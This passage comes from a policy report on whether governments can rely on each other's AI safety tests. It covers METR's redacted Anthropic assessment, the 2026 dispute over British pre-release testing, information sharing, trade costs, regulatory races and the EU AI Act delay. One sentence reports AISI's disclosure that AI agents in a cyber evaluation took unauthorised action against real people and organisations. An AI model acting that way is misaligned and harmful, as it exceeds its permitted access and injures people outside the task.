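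Anthropic did redact material from a later assessment, for which METR spent part of autumn 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, with access to extensive private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and for the most advanced models it may also be a security concern.

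METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same access might therefore disagree with METR, and a government without access couldn't tell which was right.

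A government that relies on another's tests needs the verdict, the method and some way to examine the confidential evidence, either itself or through someone it trusts. Whether it gets that access depends on the terms of the recognition agreement.

### The dispute over British testing in September 2026

Britain has tried to gather such evidence itself. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024, and developers continued to voluntarily give AISI early access to new models.

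In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) also reported the decision but gave no reason from the company.

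The model did get some outside testing. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. But METR was examining the model's ability to do AI research, and called its assessment preliminary. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Britain could learn something from this work, but it didn't replace AISI's own tests.

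Semafor described fears in Britain that reviews of frontier AI would become "the sole province of Washington". The Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and organisations on the left and right had asked for its release. Britain would in that case have had to rely on an American review without being able to read the rules behind it, which is a poor basis for recognition even between close allies.

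The reason for the next refusal is clearer. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the United States had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation: "Because they're American companies". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

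The White House was asking to review models first, not asking Britain to accept its conclusions, but in practice the difference could be small. If a company released a model soon after the American review, AISI would have little time for its own tests and might have to wait for the public version. The safeguards on that version could prevent AISI from finding abilities it would have found in a special test copy.

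*UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its pre-release access. A month later AISI spent four days testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so access to OpenAI's models had resumed by then. The episode lasted only weeks, but it showed how quickly a country can lose its ability to check a foreign review when that ability depends on a company's goodwill and another government's consent.

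### Arguments about sharing information

Institutes could make up for unequal access by sharing what they find. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sets out the case for doing so. If institutes agreed on methods, developers would face fewer conflicting demands. If they agreed on reasonable standards, developers would also have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Countries without frontier developers would have more reason to trust those that have them, and small institutes could avoid repeating work.

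Repeating a dangerous test can also cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests. Having ten institutes each run the same evaluation would create more opportunities for such an accident.

One argument against sharing is that companies may stop giving an institute information if they think it will reach their competitors, and an institute without legal powers can't force them to provide it. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Leaked test methods could help a criminal draw dangerous abilities out of a model, and leaked results could point a rival state towards promising research. Thurnherr adds that some duplication is useful in a young science, because institutes that all use the same method may all miss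 the same problem.

Thurnherr proposes sorting information by risk:

| Information | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Share with the whole network by default |
| Detailed test methods, and test results once the model is on the market | Decide case by case |
| Test results before release, access to unreleased models, companies' trade secrets | Don't share with the network by default, but perhaps with trusted allies |

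This is sensible for institutes that want to learn from one another, but it is a problem for a government that wants to rely on a foreign test. The detailed methods and early results that the government needs are in the second and third rows. Results that arrive after release can't help it decide whether to allow the release.

Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as chemical or cyber test questions and successful ways around safeguards. According to AISI's summary of the argument, publishing this material could aid misuse, and the questions could leak into the training data of future models, which would spoil the test. Under such a policy, a foreign government could see how the tester ran the evaluation and spot a low budget or an odd setup, but it couldn't check whether the withheld questions were any good.

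Agreements between two countries may therefore achieve more than the network as a whole. In 2026 AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings, and it tested the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 together with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When two institutes run a test together, both see the method and the raw results, so neither has to take the other's conclusions on trust.

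### What the Appia Foundation would add

Sharing test results is easier if assessors record the same things in the same way. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts and OpenAI helped to establish, plans to write open specifications for this. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the specifications will turn international standards and existing frameworks into practical criteria that an outside assessor can check. They will be divided into modules because different organisations often make the model, the computing infrastructure and the finished application.

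A general standard might require a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities, and a specification could go further by defining what counts as adequate evidence of such a test. That evidence might include what OpenAI says frontier assessments should disclose: the system tested, its tools, the methods of elicitation, the resources available and the checks on the results. A foreign reader of such a report would have seen the hour limits and extra access that mattered in Zero Energy. The standardised reporting that governments and companies promised in the Paris Declaration would serve a similar purpose.

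OpenAI hopes that a shared technical language will let national institutions trust each other's work. It would make reports easier to compare, and an assessor could reuse evidence about a model when examining an application built on it. But OpenAI is helping shape criteria that assessors may later apply to OpenAI. Outsiders can spot a weak criterion because the criteria are published openly, but publication doesn't give them the power to change it. The specifications also can't determine how much risk a country should accept, and they don't give a foreign government the right to see evidence that a developer wants to keep secret.

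## How much do trade and testing gain from recognition?

Recognition agreements have probably increased trade in manufactured goods, though estimates of the effect vary widely. No one seems to have measured the cost of duplicated assessments for AI. Small developers that need certificates in several countries have the most to gain from recognition. For frontier developers, assessment fees are tiny compared with the cost of building a model, so the better argument for recognition is that it could free skilled evaluators for other work.

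### The cost of repeated assessments

A firm that sells in *n* countries, each with its own compulsory assessment, pays for *n* assessments. Some of the work, such as running the tests and documenting the data, is the same in every country. If this common work costs C and checking the results against one country's rule costs L, the firm pays n × (C + L) without recognition. If the countries accept each other's certificates, one assessor can do the common work once and then check the results against each rule, for C + n × L. If they accept each other's rules, the firm pays only C + L.

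Suppose C is €30,000, L is €10,000 and there are five countries. A small developer sells €400,000 a year in each country and a large one sells €40 million.

| | Cost of assessments | Share of small developer's sales | Share of large developer's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition | €200,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Countries accept certificates | €80,000 | 4% | 0.04% |
| Countries accept rules | €40,000 | 2% | 0.02% |

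Recognition of certificates saves each developer €120,000, but that amount is significant only for the small one. It could also change where the small developer sells. Suppose a sixth country would bring it €30,000 in profit before assessment. The small developer would stay out if it had to pay €40,000 for an assessment, but would enter if recognition reduced this to €10,000 for an extra check. The large developer, with a hundred times the sales, would enter either way.

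These costs are invented, but the difference in firm size is realistic. Cernat reports in *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* that the average small or medium-sized EU exporter sold less than €1 million abroad in 2020, while the average larger one sold more than €25 million. The same fee is therefore at least 25 times as large a share of the smaller firm's export sales.

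The example leaves out the cost of changing a product to meet different rules, which recognizing certificates doesn't reduce. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite estimates that regulatory and similar barriers add 21.5% to the cost of American goods exported to the EU, and 25.4% in the other direction. They think duplicated testing accounts for no more than a few percentage points of these increases. In telecoms equipment, the barriers still added about 20% even though a recognition agreement was working well.

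In a 2016 survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, however, over 90% of the certification problems involved procedures rather than an inability to meet the foreign rule, according to Cernat. But this figure counts problems without weighing their cost, so differences between rules may still cause most of the expense.

### Trade gains for members and outsiders

*Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004) studies manufacturing trade among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. It compares trade in each industry before and after agreements on standards, controlling for fixed differences between pairs of countries and for changes in each country's industries. It then adds a control for political and economic relations that might have brought two countries closer over the same years.

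A crucial detail was whether an agreement had a restrictive *rule of origin*, which limits recognition to goods made in the member countries. The table converts the estimates into percentage changes.

| Agreement | Imports from members | With further control | Imports from outsiders | With further control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, no origin rule | +89% | +38% | +118% | +29% |
| Recognition with origin rule | More than tenfold | Elevenfold | −38% | −51% |
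| One harmonisation directive | +32% | +58% | +10% | +5% |

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Adding one control cut the estimated gain from open recognition by more than half, and Chen and Mattoo suggest that the tenfold increase may reflect how little the affected industries traded beforehand. The data also end only three years after the United States and the EU signed their agreement, and only two of its six sectoral parts were still operating when Correia de Brito and colleagues reviewed it. Some of the growth in trade may therefore have had other causes. The published version, *Regionalism in standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008), keeps the main conclusion that recognition generally promotes trade unless it comes with restrictive rules of origin.

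An origin rule can hurt a developer from a country outside the agreement even if its own costs don't change. Suppose the EU and Singapore recognise each other's assessors, and a Kenyan developer has its scan reader tested in Singapore. The EU would accept the certificate if there were no origin rule, but with one, the developer still pays for a second assessment in Europe, which its Singaporean competitors no longer need.

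Poorer countries outside the agreements lost the most. Under agreements with origin rules, exports from developed outsiders fell by 28% and those from developing outsiders by about 40%. The gap was wider under harmonisation, where exports from developed outsiders rose by 34% and those from developing outsiders fell by 16%. Chen and Mattoo argue that this is because a stricter common rule raises the cost of each product more for firms in poorer countries, and because those firms save less from selling one design in several markets.

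Tougher competition is another explanation. Reyes found, in a 2012 study of electronics that Correia de Brito and colleagues discuss, that EU harmonisation drew in new exporters, which took market share from existing ones. Rich countries gained overall and developing countries lost. The study didn't cover recognition agreements, so it casts more doubt on the explanation for harmonisation than on the harm from origin rules.

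Other research mostly finds gains too. Of nine qualitative studies of recognition agreements in the OECD survey, six found a clear increase in trade and three found little or none. Two of three statistical studies found an increase. Cernat, a European Commission trade official who favours more agreements, estimates that they raise exports by 15% to 40%. But Pelkmans concludes in *Mutual Recognition in Goods and Services* that recognition by itself contributed only modestly to free movement within the EU.

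Income also changes less than trade does, because firms that export less can sell more at home. *General equilibrium effects of technical non-tariff measures* estimates that changes in technical rules between 2012 and 2017 reduced world trade by 1.4% but real income by 0.06%. Removing such barriers would presumably also raise income much less than trade.

### From manufactured goods to AI services

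AI services differ from these goods in ways that could raise or lower the value of recognition. A developer can offer an online model abroad without shipping anything, so assessment may be a large part of the cost of entering a market. Delay may also matter more. A three-month wait for a second certificate is a nuisance for a pump manufacturer, but it could use up much of the commercial life of an AI model that will soon be replaced.

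However, few governments require a certificate for AI, and recognition can't save a firm the cost of a certificate that no government requires. Agreements have also worked best for lower-risk goods. Correia de Brito and colleagues found very few agreements in heavily regulated sectors such as chemicals and cars, where trade barriers tend to be highest. High-risk AI may be more like those sectors than like lower-risk goods such as radios.

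There is little direct evidence on services. CFI.co's *OECD* (2016) describes research finding that harmonised rules help services trade most between countries already fairly open to foreign firms. Where large barriers remain, governments have to lower them first. An AI company that can't lawfully move customer data out of a country, for example, would gain little from having its safety certificate accepted there.

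### Estimates of what AI rules cost

Most estimates for AI are forecasts of the cost of complying with one set of rules, and many come from people with an interest in the result. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that helped prepare the European Commission's cost assessment for the AI Act, estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the Commission's assessment to predict that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years.

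CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) objects that this figure applied a 17% compliance cost to all AI spending. CEPS had expected only about 10% of AI systems to face the main duties, and the full 17% to apply only to firms that did not already meet any of the requirements. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes a related dispute over quality management systems, which Commission staff left out of their estimate because they believed most AI companies already had them. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but less so for a new company with ten employees. Both calculations predate the final Act.

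Industry estimates of a single firm's yearly costs are higher than official ones. Digital Poland's *We are at risk of regulatory failure* (2025) reports that small companies expect to spend up to €200,000 a year on the AI Act. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece, cites a German AI Association figure of €300,000, about two-thirds of it for certification. Robert Kilian co-wrote *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of the Act's standards, with Jäck and Ebel. He sits on the board of the German association, whose members would like compliance to be cheaper, but he also runs a company that earns money from testing AI.

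Recognition could reduce the certification costs in such a bill, but only for products that need an outside certificate. The Singaporean developer assesses its own hiring system for the EU, so it would save nothing there.

American estimates are just as uncertain. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that California's economists expected a firm to spend 120 hours, or $6,768, on its first privacy risk assessment under proposed rules. Rinehart, who writes for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, thinks such figures are too low. He asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and their answers ranged from 90 to 580 hours, which mainly shows how uncertain these estimates are. Industry groups also said a federal estimate for reporting on advanced models was too low. Firms have a reason to exaggerate these costs and agencies to understate them,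 and government auditors have found large errors in both directions.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance for frontier models would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model, with the lowest share for the largest models. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it based its estimate on a draft of the Act. For a model costing about €2 billion, it expected outside evaluation to cost €410,201. If ten countries each required that evaluation, the developer would pay about €4.1 million, or 0.2% of its investment. Even if evaluations now cost ten times as much, the share would be about 2%.

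The concern about small firms is also weaker for frontier AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), neither California's nor New York's frontier law is aimed at small developers, and both define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Governments can also cut small firms' costs without making an agreement with another country. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simpler AI Act paperwork for smaller companies, which it expected to save them at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025).

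### The business case for common standards

The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that differing national requirements raise costs, slow AI adoption and make it harder for companies to work together across borders. AI products often combine parts from several countries, so a shared standard would let a buyer and its suppliers use the same terms and evidence. The chamber, which represents more than 45 million companies, also wants mutual recognition and says international standards can help small firms enter new markets.

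The chamber asks governments to refer to international, industry-led standards in their laws and purchasing, and suggests letting conformance with a standard count as meeting a legal requirement. This would avoid repeated tests, but it would also give whoever wrote the standard a say in what the law requires. The chamber acknowledges that standards are "not a substitute for the role of governments". It gives no figures for what differing standards cost now or what common ones would save.

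### Scarce evaluators and independent repetition

One safety argument for recognition is that it saves evaluators' time. Suppose four AI safety institutes can each run six thorough evaluations a year, and developers release six important models. If every institute gives every model the same cyber test, they use all 24 evaluations and learn about only one kind of danger. By dividing the work and trusting each other's results, they could use those 24 evaluations to test all six models for cyber abilities, biological risks, dangerous behaviour by agents and weak safeguards.

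Evaluators are plausibly scarce, though firm numbers are hard to find. AISI's Zero Energy network alone took five months to build. The EU's delays in designating assessors may be another sign of scarcity, but they may have had administrative causes.

Recognition also takes up specialists' time, because they have to examine the foreign assessors, negotiate the agreement and keep checking that it works. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that the European Commission, American regulators and Japan all found that this took a lot of resources. The researchers expect recognition to reduce regulators' own testing eventually, but found no empirical evidence that it does. Maintaining an agreement could be especially demanding for AI, because the tests change so often.

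The main objection is that a second test can catch the first tester's mistakes. Suppose each institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If two institutes test the model and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same method, their mistakes will be related. If half of that 20% comes from a flaw in the shared method that makes both institutes fail together, the chance that both miss the ability rises to about 11%.

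A second test with a different method is therefore worth much more than a copy of the first, at least for finding missed dangers. A copy can reveal a mistake in setup, like the one in Zero Energy, or an unlucky run. When laboratories can closely reproduce a routine measurement, another test may find so little that the evaluators' time is better spent on a different danger. Frontier evaluations are still far from routine, and the damage from a missed ability could far exceed the cost of repeating a test.

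## Do countries weaken safety rules to compete, and would shared standards stop them?

Governments have weakened or delayed some AI rules partly because they feared falling behind, but research on other industries gives little support to the idea that competition usually weakens protections. A shared standard would stop a race to the bottom only if it set a minimum that governments had to keep. A promise to accept whatever a partner country certifies could make the race worse, because it would put countries with stricter rules at a greater competitive disadvantage.

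### A race between two countries

Suppose countries A and B each choose strict or lax rules for frontier models. Strict rules prevent accidents but slow developers down and raise their expenses. If only one country is lax, it attracts developers and investment from the other. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
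| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 points by being strict and 4 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being strict and 2 by being lax. Lax rules therefore give A one more point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose lax rules and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

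A binding minimum standard at the strict level removes the lax option. Both countries then get 3, because neither can undercut the other to get 4 and leave it with 1. The minimum has to cover enforcement as well as the text of the law, since a government could otherwise pass the strict rule and never inspect anyone. A voluntary minimum leaves the lax option open, so the table stays the same.

Now suppose there is no floor, but each country must admit any model that the other has certified under its own rules. If A is strict and B is lax, B's models go on sale in A. A suffers the accidents its law was meant to prevent, while its own developers still pay to comply, so its payoff falls from 1 to 0. Lax rules were already the better choice for A, but being strict alone now lowers its payoff by two points instead of one. A avoids the extra loss if it accepts only certificates showing that a model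 meets A's own rule and B's certifiers are honest.

A country with a large market can also refuse entry to models that don't meet its rule. Suppose both countries do this and developers need access to both markets. A country that goes lax while its partner stays strict now gets 2 instead of 4, because its developers must either comply anyway or give up their exports. That is less than the 3 it gets by staying strict, so mutual strictness is stable.

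| Arrangement | Partner is strict: choose strict / lax | Partner is lax: choose strict / lax | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3 / 4 | 1 / 2 | Both lax |
| Binding floor | 3 / not allowed | Can't happen | Both strict |
| Unconditional recognition | 3 / 4 | 0 / 2 | Both lax |
| Both markets refuse non-compliant models | 3 / 2 | 1 / 2 | Both strict or both lax |

In the last row, it is also stable for both countries to be lax, so the outcome depends heavily on what each government expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be strict with probability *p*, strict rules give A an average of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), while lax rules give it 2. Strict rules are better when *p* is above one half. A public commitment to strict rules by one country could therefore be enough to persuade the other to adopt them.

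If only A has a large market, B still has a reason to match A's strict rules. But A could get 4 by relaxing its rules, because losing B's small market wouldn't hurt it much. A would need another reason to stay strict, such as pressure from its voters.

Unconditional recognition also takes away each country's power to refuse entry to models the other has certified, which may do more harm than the lost point. If a strict minimum standard were already in place, recognition would be harmless because neither country could certify a lax model.

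This holds only if a country that is lax alone gets more than 3. For that, developers must care enough about the rules to move, and the investment they bring must be worth more than the extra accidents. The Future Society estimated that compliance costs at most 1.34% of the investment in a frontier model. If that is roughly right, electricity, chips and researchers may matter more than rules when a developer decides where to work.

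The game also assumes that both countries are alike, that rules are either strict or lax, and that each government chooses once without knowing the other's choice. Real governments can respond to each other. If A loosened its rules and B responded by loosening its own for good, A would gain one point in the first year and lose one in every later year. A should then stay strict if it values each year's points at least half as much as the previous year's. However, B can respond only if it notices, and weak enforcement is easier to hide than a repealed law.

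Even a binding minimum safety standard can fail if it applies to the wrong developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a generalist and a specialist developer who both invest in the safety of the same technology, and a regulator who sets a minimum for each. The paper proves that such minimums can make the technology less safe, perhaps because one developer does less when the other must do more. Well-targeted minimums can make the technology safer and leave both developers better off.

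### Evidence from pollution and labour rules

Virtually all the scholars who have examined the claim that heavy trade leads countries to gradually strip away their protections challenge it, according to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a volume of essays on globalisation. This suggests that the first table does not describe most regulation. The volume grew out of *Trading Up*, in which the political scientist David Vogel argues that trade can even make rules stricter. He calls this the *California effect*, after the American state with the strictest limits on car exhaust. Manufacturers had to build cleaner cars to sell them there, and once they had, they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere.

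Some statistical evidence from outside the United States supports this. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* compares car emission standards in many countries. Developing countries that exported cars and parts to places with stricter standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. Trade may not be the whole cause, since a government that plans to clean up its car industry may also encourage carmakers to export to stricter markets.

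California's influence looks much weaker in other areas. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) used data on the cost of complying with pollution rules in each American state from 1977 to 1994, and found that California played at best a minor role in changes in other states.

These results are compatible, because Vogel's example concerns a product, while most pollution control concerns how goods are made. California can test the exhaust of an imported car, but it can't tell from a steel beam how much smoke the steelworks produced. Labour rules have the same problem, since a shirt looks the same whether or not the factory had fire exits. An importing country can demand records or send inspectors, but that is harder than testing the product.

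Some AI rules cover the model being sold, and others cover how its developer operates. A government can test whether a model on sale refuses to help with a bioweapon, but the model's answers won't show whether the developer protects the weights from theft or supervises the systems it uses internally. A large market can therefore raise standards for the models it buys more easily than standards for what happens inside a foreign lab, where some of the most serious frontier risks could arise.

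Competition could also discourage governments from strengthening weak rules, even if none repeals a strong one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a 1999 article by Porter on trade and pollution, whose title gives "stuck at the bottom" as an alternative to a race to the bottom. A study that looks only for falling standards would miss this effect, which is a particular concern for AI because most countries have few AI rules to repeal.

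### The Brussels effect

The European Union has influenced more foreign rules than California has. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argues that the EU can set standards for much of the world without anyone's agreement. The effect depends on a large market, a capable regulator and a preference for strict rules. Firms must also be unable to avoid the rules by moving, and must find it expensive to make a separate version of their products for Europe.

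Suppose a developer has adapted its hiring system to EU law. Selling that version everywhere would lose it €1 million a year in sales outside the EU, because some customers prefer a cheaper system with fewer checks. Maintaining a second version would cost €3 million a year, so the developer sells the European version worldwide, and job applicants in Kenya benefit from a law that doesn't apply to them. If the lost sales came to €5 million, the developer would maintain two versions and the Kenyan applicants would not benefit.

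The Brussels effect can be *de facto*, when companies change their products outside Europe to match EU law, or *de jure*, when other governments copy the law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) examined a draft of the AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* and tentatively predicted both effects for parts of it. They expected companies to export the European version of medical devices, some systems for managing workers and some legal software. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and government systems, which companies already adapt to each region.

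The cost of making a separate version for Europe depends partly on how early developers have to split the product. If a rule affects training data or basic design, they must split it early and develop two versions in parallel. But they can switch on a label or filter for European users alone. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected requirements such as risk management, accuracy and robustness to spread beyond Europe more readily than notices telling people they are talking to a machine.

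They also expected governments that trade heavily with the EU to adopt similar rules, partly because their own exporters would already be following them. Few have done so so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the main country to have passed laws modelled on the Act, and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar ones. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* likewise expected the Act to affect many systems abroad without setting the world's standard.

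Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives two reasons why other countries may not copy the EU's AI Act as widely as they copied its data protection law. Privacy was a familiar problem with established legal principles, whereas the risks of AI are much less certain. The Act also consists largely of procedures and leaves many details open. Crum thinks governments are more likely to try different approaches and borrow what works. Rules could then improve without a treaty, but only if governments have time to learn from their mistakes.

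Evidence on how companies respond to EU rules is mixed. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American technology firms fought EU digital rules in court or made separate versions for Europe. But *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of those that cite the Act in their disclosures, 47% are headquartered outside the EU.

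That percentage makes the effect look larger than it is. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. The 47% therefore comes to about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. But it applies to any company whose systems people use in the EU, so many are probably just obeying the law. Citing the Act also doesn't prove that a company has changed its products in Kenya or Japan.

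The behaviour of frontier developers is somewhat better evidence that market access matters. Hajdari writes that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models because they want to keep selling in Europe. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) also predicts that the code will have a global impact, but acknowledges that experts dispute how much others will copy EU rules on AI.

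### Why the EU postponed its AI duties

In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers attribute the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, although the delay looks at first like part of a race to the bottom. They argue that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much, and that the changes don't reduce the level of protection the Act seeks.

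There is good evidence for this explanation, since most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026. The first version of the proposal also fits it. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes the European Commission's plan to link the starting date to the availability of standards and other support, with a maximum delay of 16 months. The duties would therefore have started sooner if the standards had been ready early. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which delay the duties by the full 16 months for systems such as hiring software.

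But competition was also a motive. Reuters reported that the Commission's November 2025 proposal was an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025, *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) connects the package to former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, and mentions targets for cutting administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for smaller ones by 2029. Those targets cover every kind of business, so the lack of AI standards can't explain them.

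It also can't explain some of the other amendments. The Act had required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Companies now have to take measures to support this knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers justified the change mainly by the burden on smaller firms.

Several writers also see American influence. *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot* (Fattahi, 2025) attributes the retreat to pressure from the United States and competition from China. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that American lobbying for deregulation affected the EU's priorities. Crum wrote in August 2025 that the Commission was considering a pause because of American pressure, but added that European companies and politicians were asking for much the same thing. Because American and European demands were so similar, it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

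Most likely, the missing standards would have caused some delay anyway, and concern about competitiveness made a long and certain delay more attractive than alternatives such as the Commission trying to fill the gap with its own common specifications.

American pressure also differs from the race in the game, where a country lowers its rules because its neighbour offers developers better terms. A government threatened with a tariff, for example, may lower its rules even if no developer would have moved. A shared floor prevents the race, but a powerful country could use the same threats to make others leave the agreement.

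A floor wouldn't have produced the missing documents either. Shared technical standards that told developers and assessors how to meet the law might have prevented this delay if they had been finished on time.

The same regulation also made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the earlier bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. No government gains much by attracting makers of "nudification" apps, so banning them barely affects competitiveness. The delayed duties for high-risk systems, by contrast, affect software that European companies want to build and sell.

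### Rivalry between the United States and China

American politicians have been much more open about the link between rivalry and regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects their statements. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in 2025, arguing that its requirements threatened American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Supporters made the same argument for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but which didn't become law.

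These statements show that rivalry is a popular argument for deregulation, but it may not be the cause. A company that wants lower costs has an incentive to mention China, as does a politician who dislikes regulation in general. Abiri thinks the argument persists because it serves powerful interests. If he is right, an agreement that bound China to the same rules would remove the argument but not most of the opposition to regulation.

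China's rules are also stricter than the American debate often suggests. Abiri reports that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its Ernie chatbot for about six months while regulators completed the compulsory security assessment. This oversight shows that China is willing to slow its developers down, but not necessarily for safety, since much of it protects political control.

China also shows signs of competitive pressure. The final version of its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement, and Reuters judged the result far less onerous. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri quotes, argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Chinese officials deliberate in private, so their intentions are hard to establish.

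Britain is closer to the case of a country stuck with weak rules. Abiri writes that ministers delayed a comprehensive AI bill because they feared overly prescriptive rules would scare off investment. The *Guardian* report he cites also mentions plans for a broader bill, so this fear may not have been the only reason. If it was the main one, competition kept Britain from adopting new rules but didn't make it repeal existing ones.

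Other governments have regulated AI despite the competition, including South Korea, New York and California, where several leading developers are based. These laws are evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that no government is willing to regulate first. They are weaker evidence against the view that competition limits how strict the rules are, since South Korea, for instance, left certification optional.

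### The argument of *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

Abiri disputes the assumption that countries benefit from deregulation. He argues that the case for it holds only if a country that moves faster gains a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down a lot, and the lead brings more security than countries lose by going without the safeguards.

Abiri notes that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though American private investment in AI in 2024 was more than ten times China's. Research spreads through publications, downloadable models and people who change jobs.

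Those figures are old and may understate the gap at the time. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but scores bunch together when the best models are close to the maximum. People's votes may also miss differences in harder work, such as finding security flaws.

A better argument for racing is that even a short lead could matter if it gives a country a growing advantage. Horowitz and colleagues, in a 2018 report that Abiri cites, argued that early leadership in AI would compound across intelligence, cyber operations and military planning. AI that speeds up AI research could have the same effect. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, so his case depends heavily on the claim that it wouldn't bring them.

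His argument that rules cost less than their opponents claim is better supported. He cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. He also cites later work by Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. For similar reasons, Fattahi doubts that delaying the AI Act will close the gap. If they are right, the EU gave up some protection for very little competitive benefit.

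Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. He presents a survey about digital assets as early data on AI regulation. In it, 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth. He also reports that firms in a British *regulatory sandbox*, a scheme for testing financial products under supervision, raised more money than other firms, but the regulator may have picked firms that were already more promising. After a series of reforms, the median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. That suggests a well-funded regulator can work faster, but ten months is still a long delay for an AI developer.

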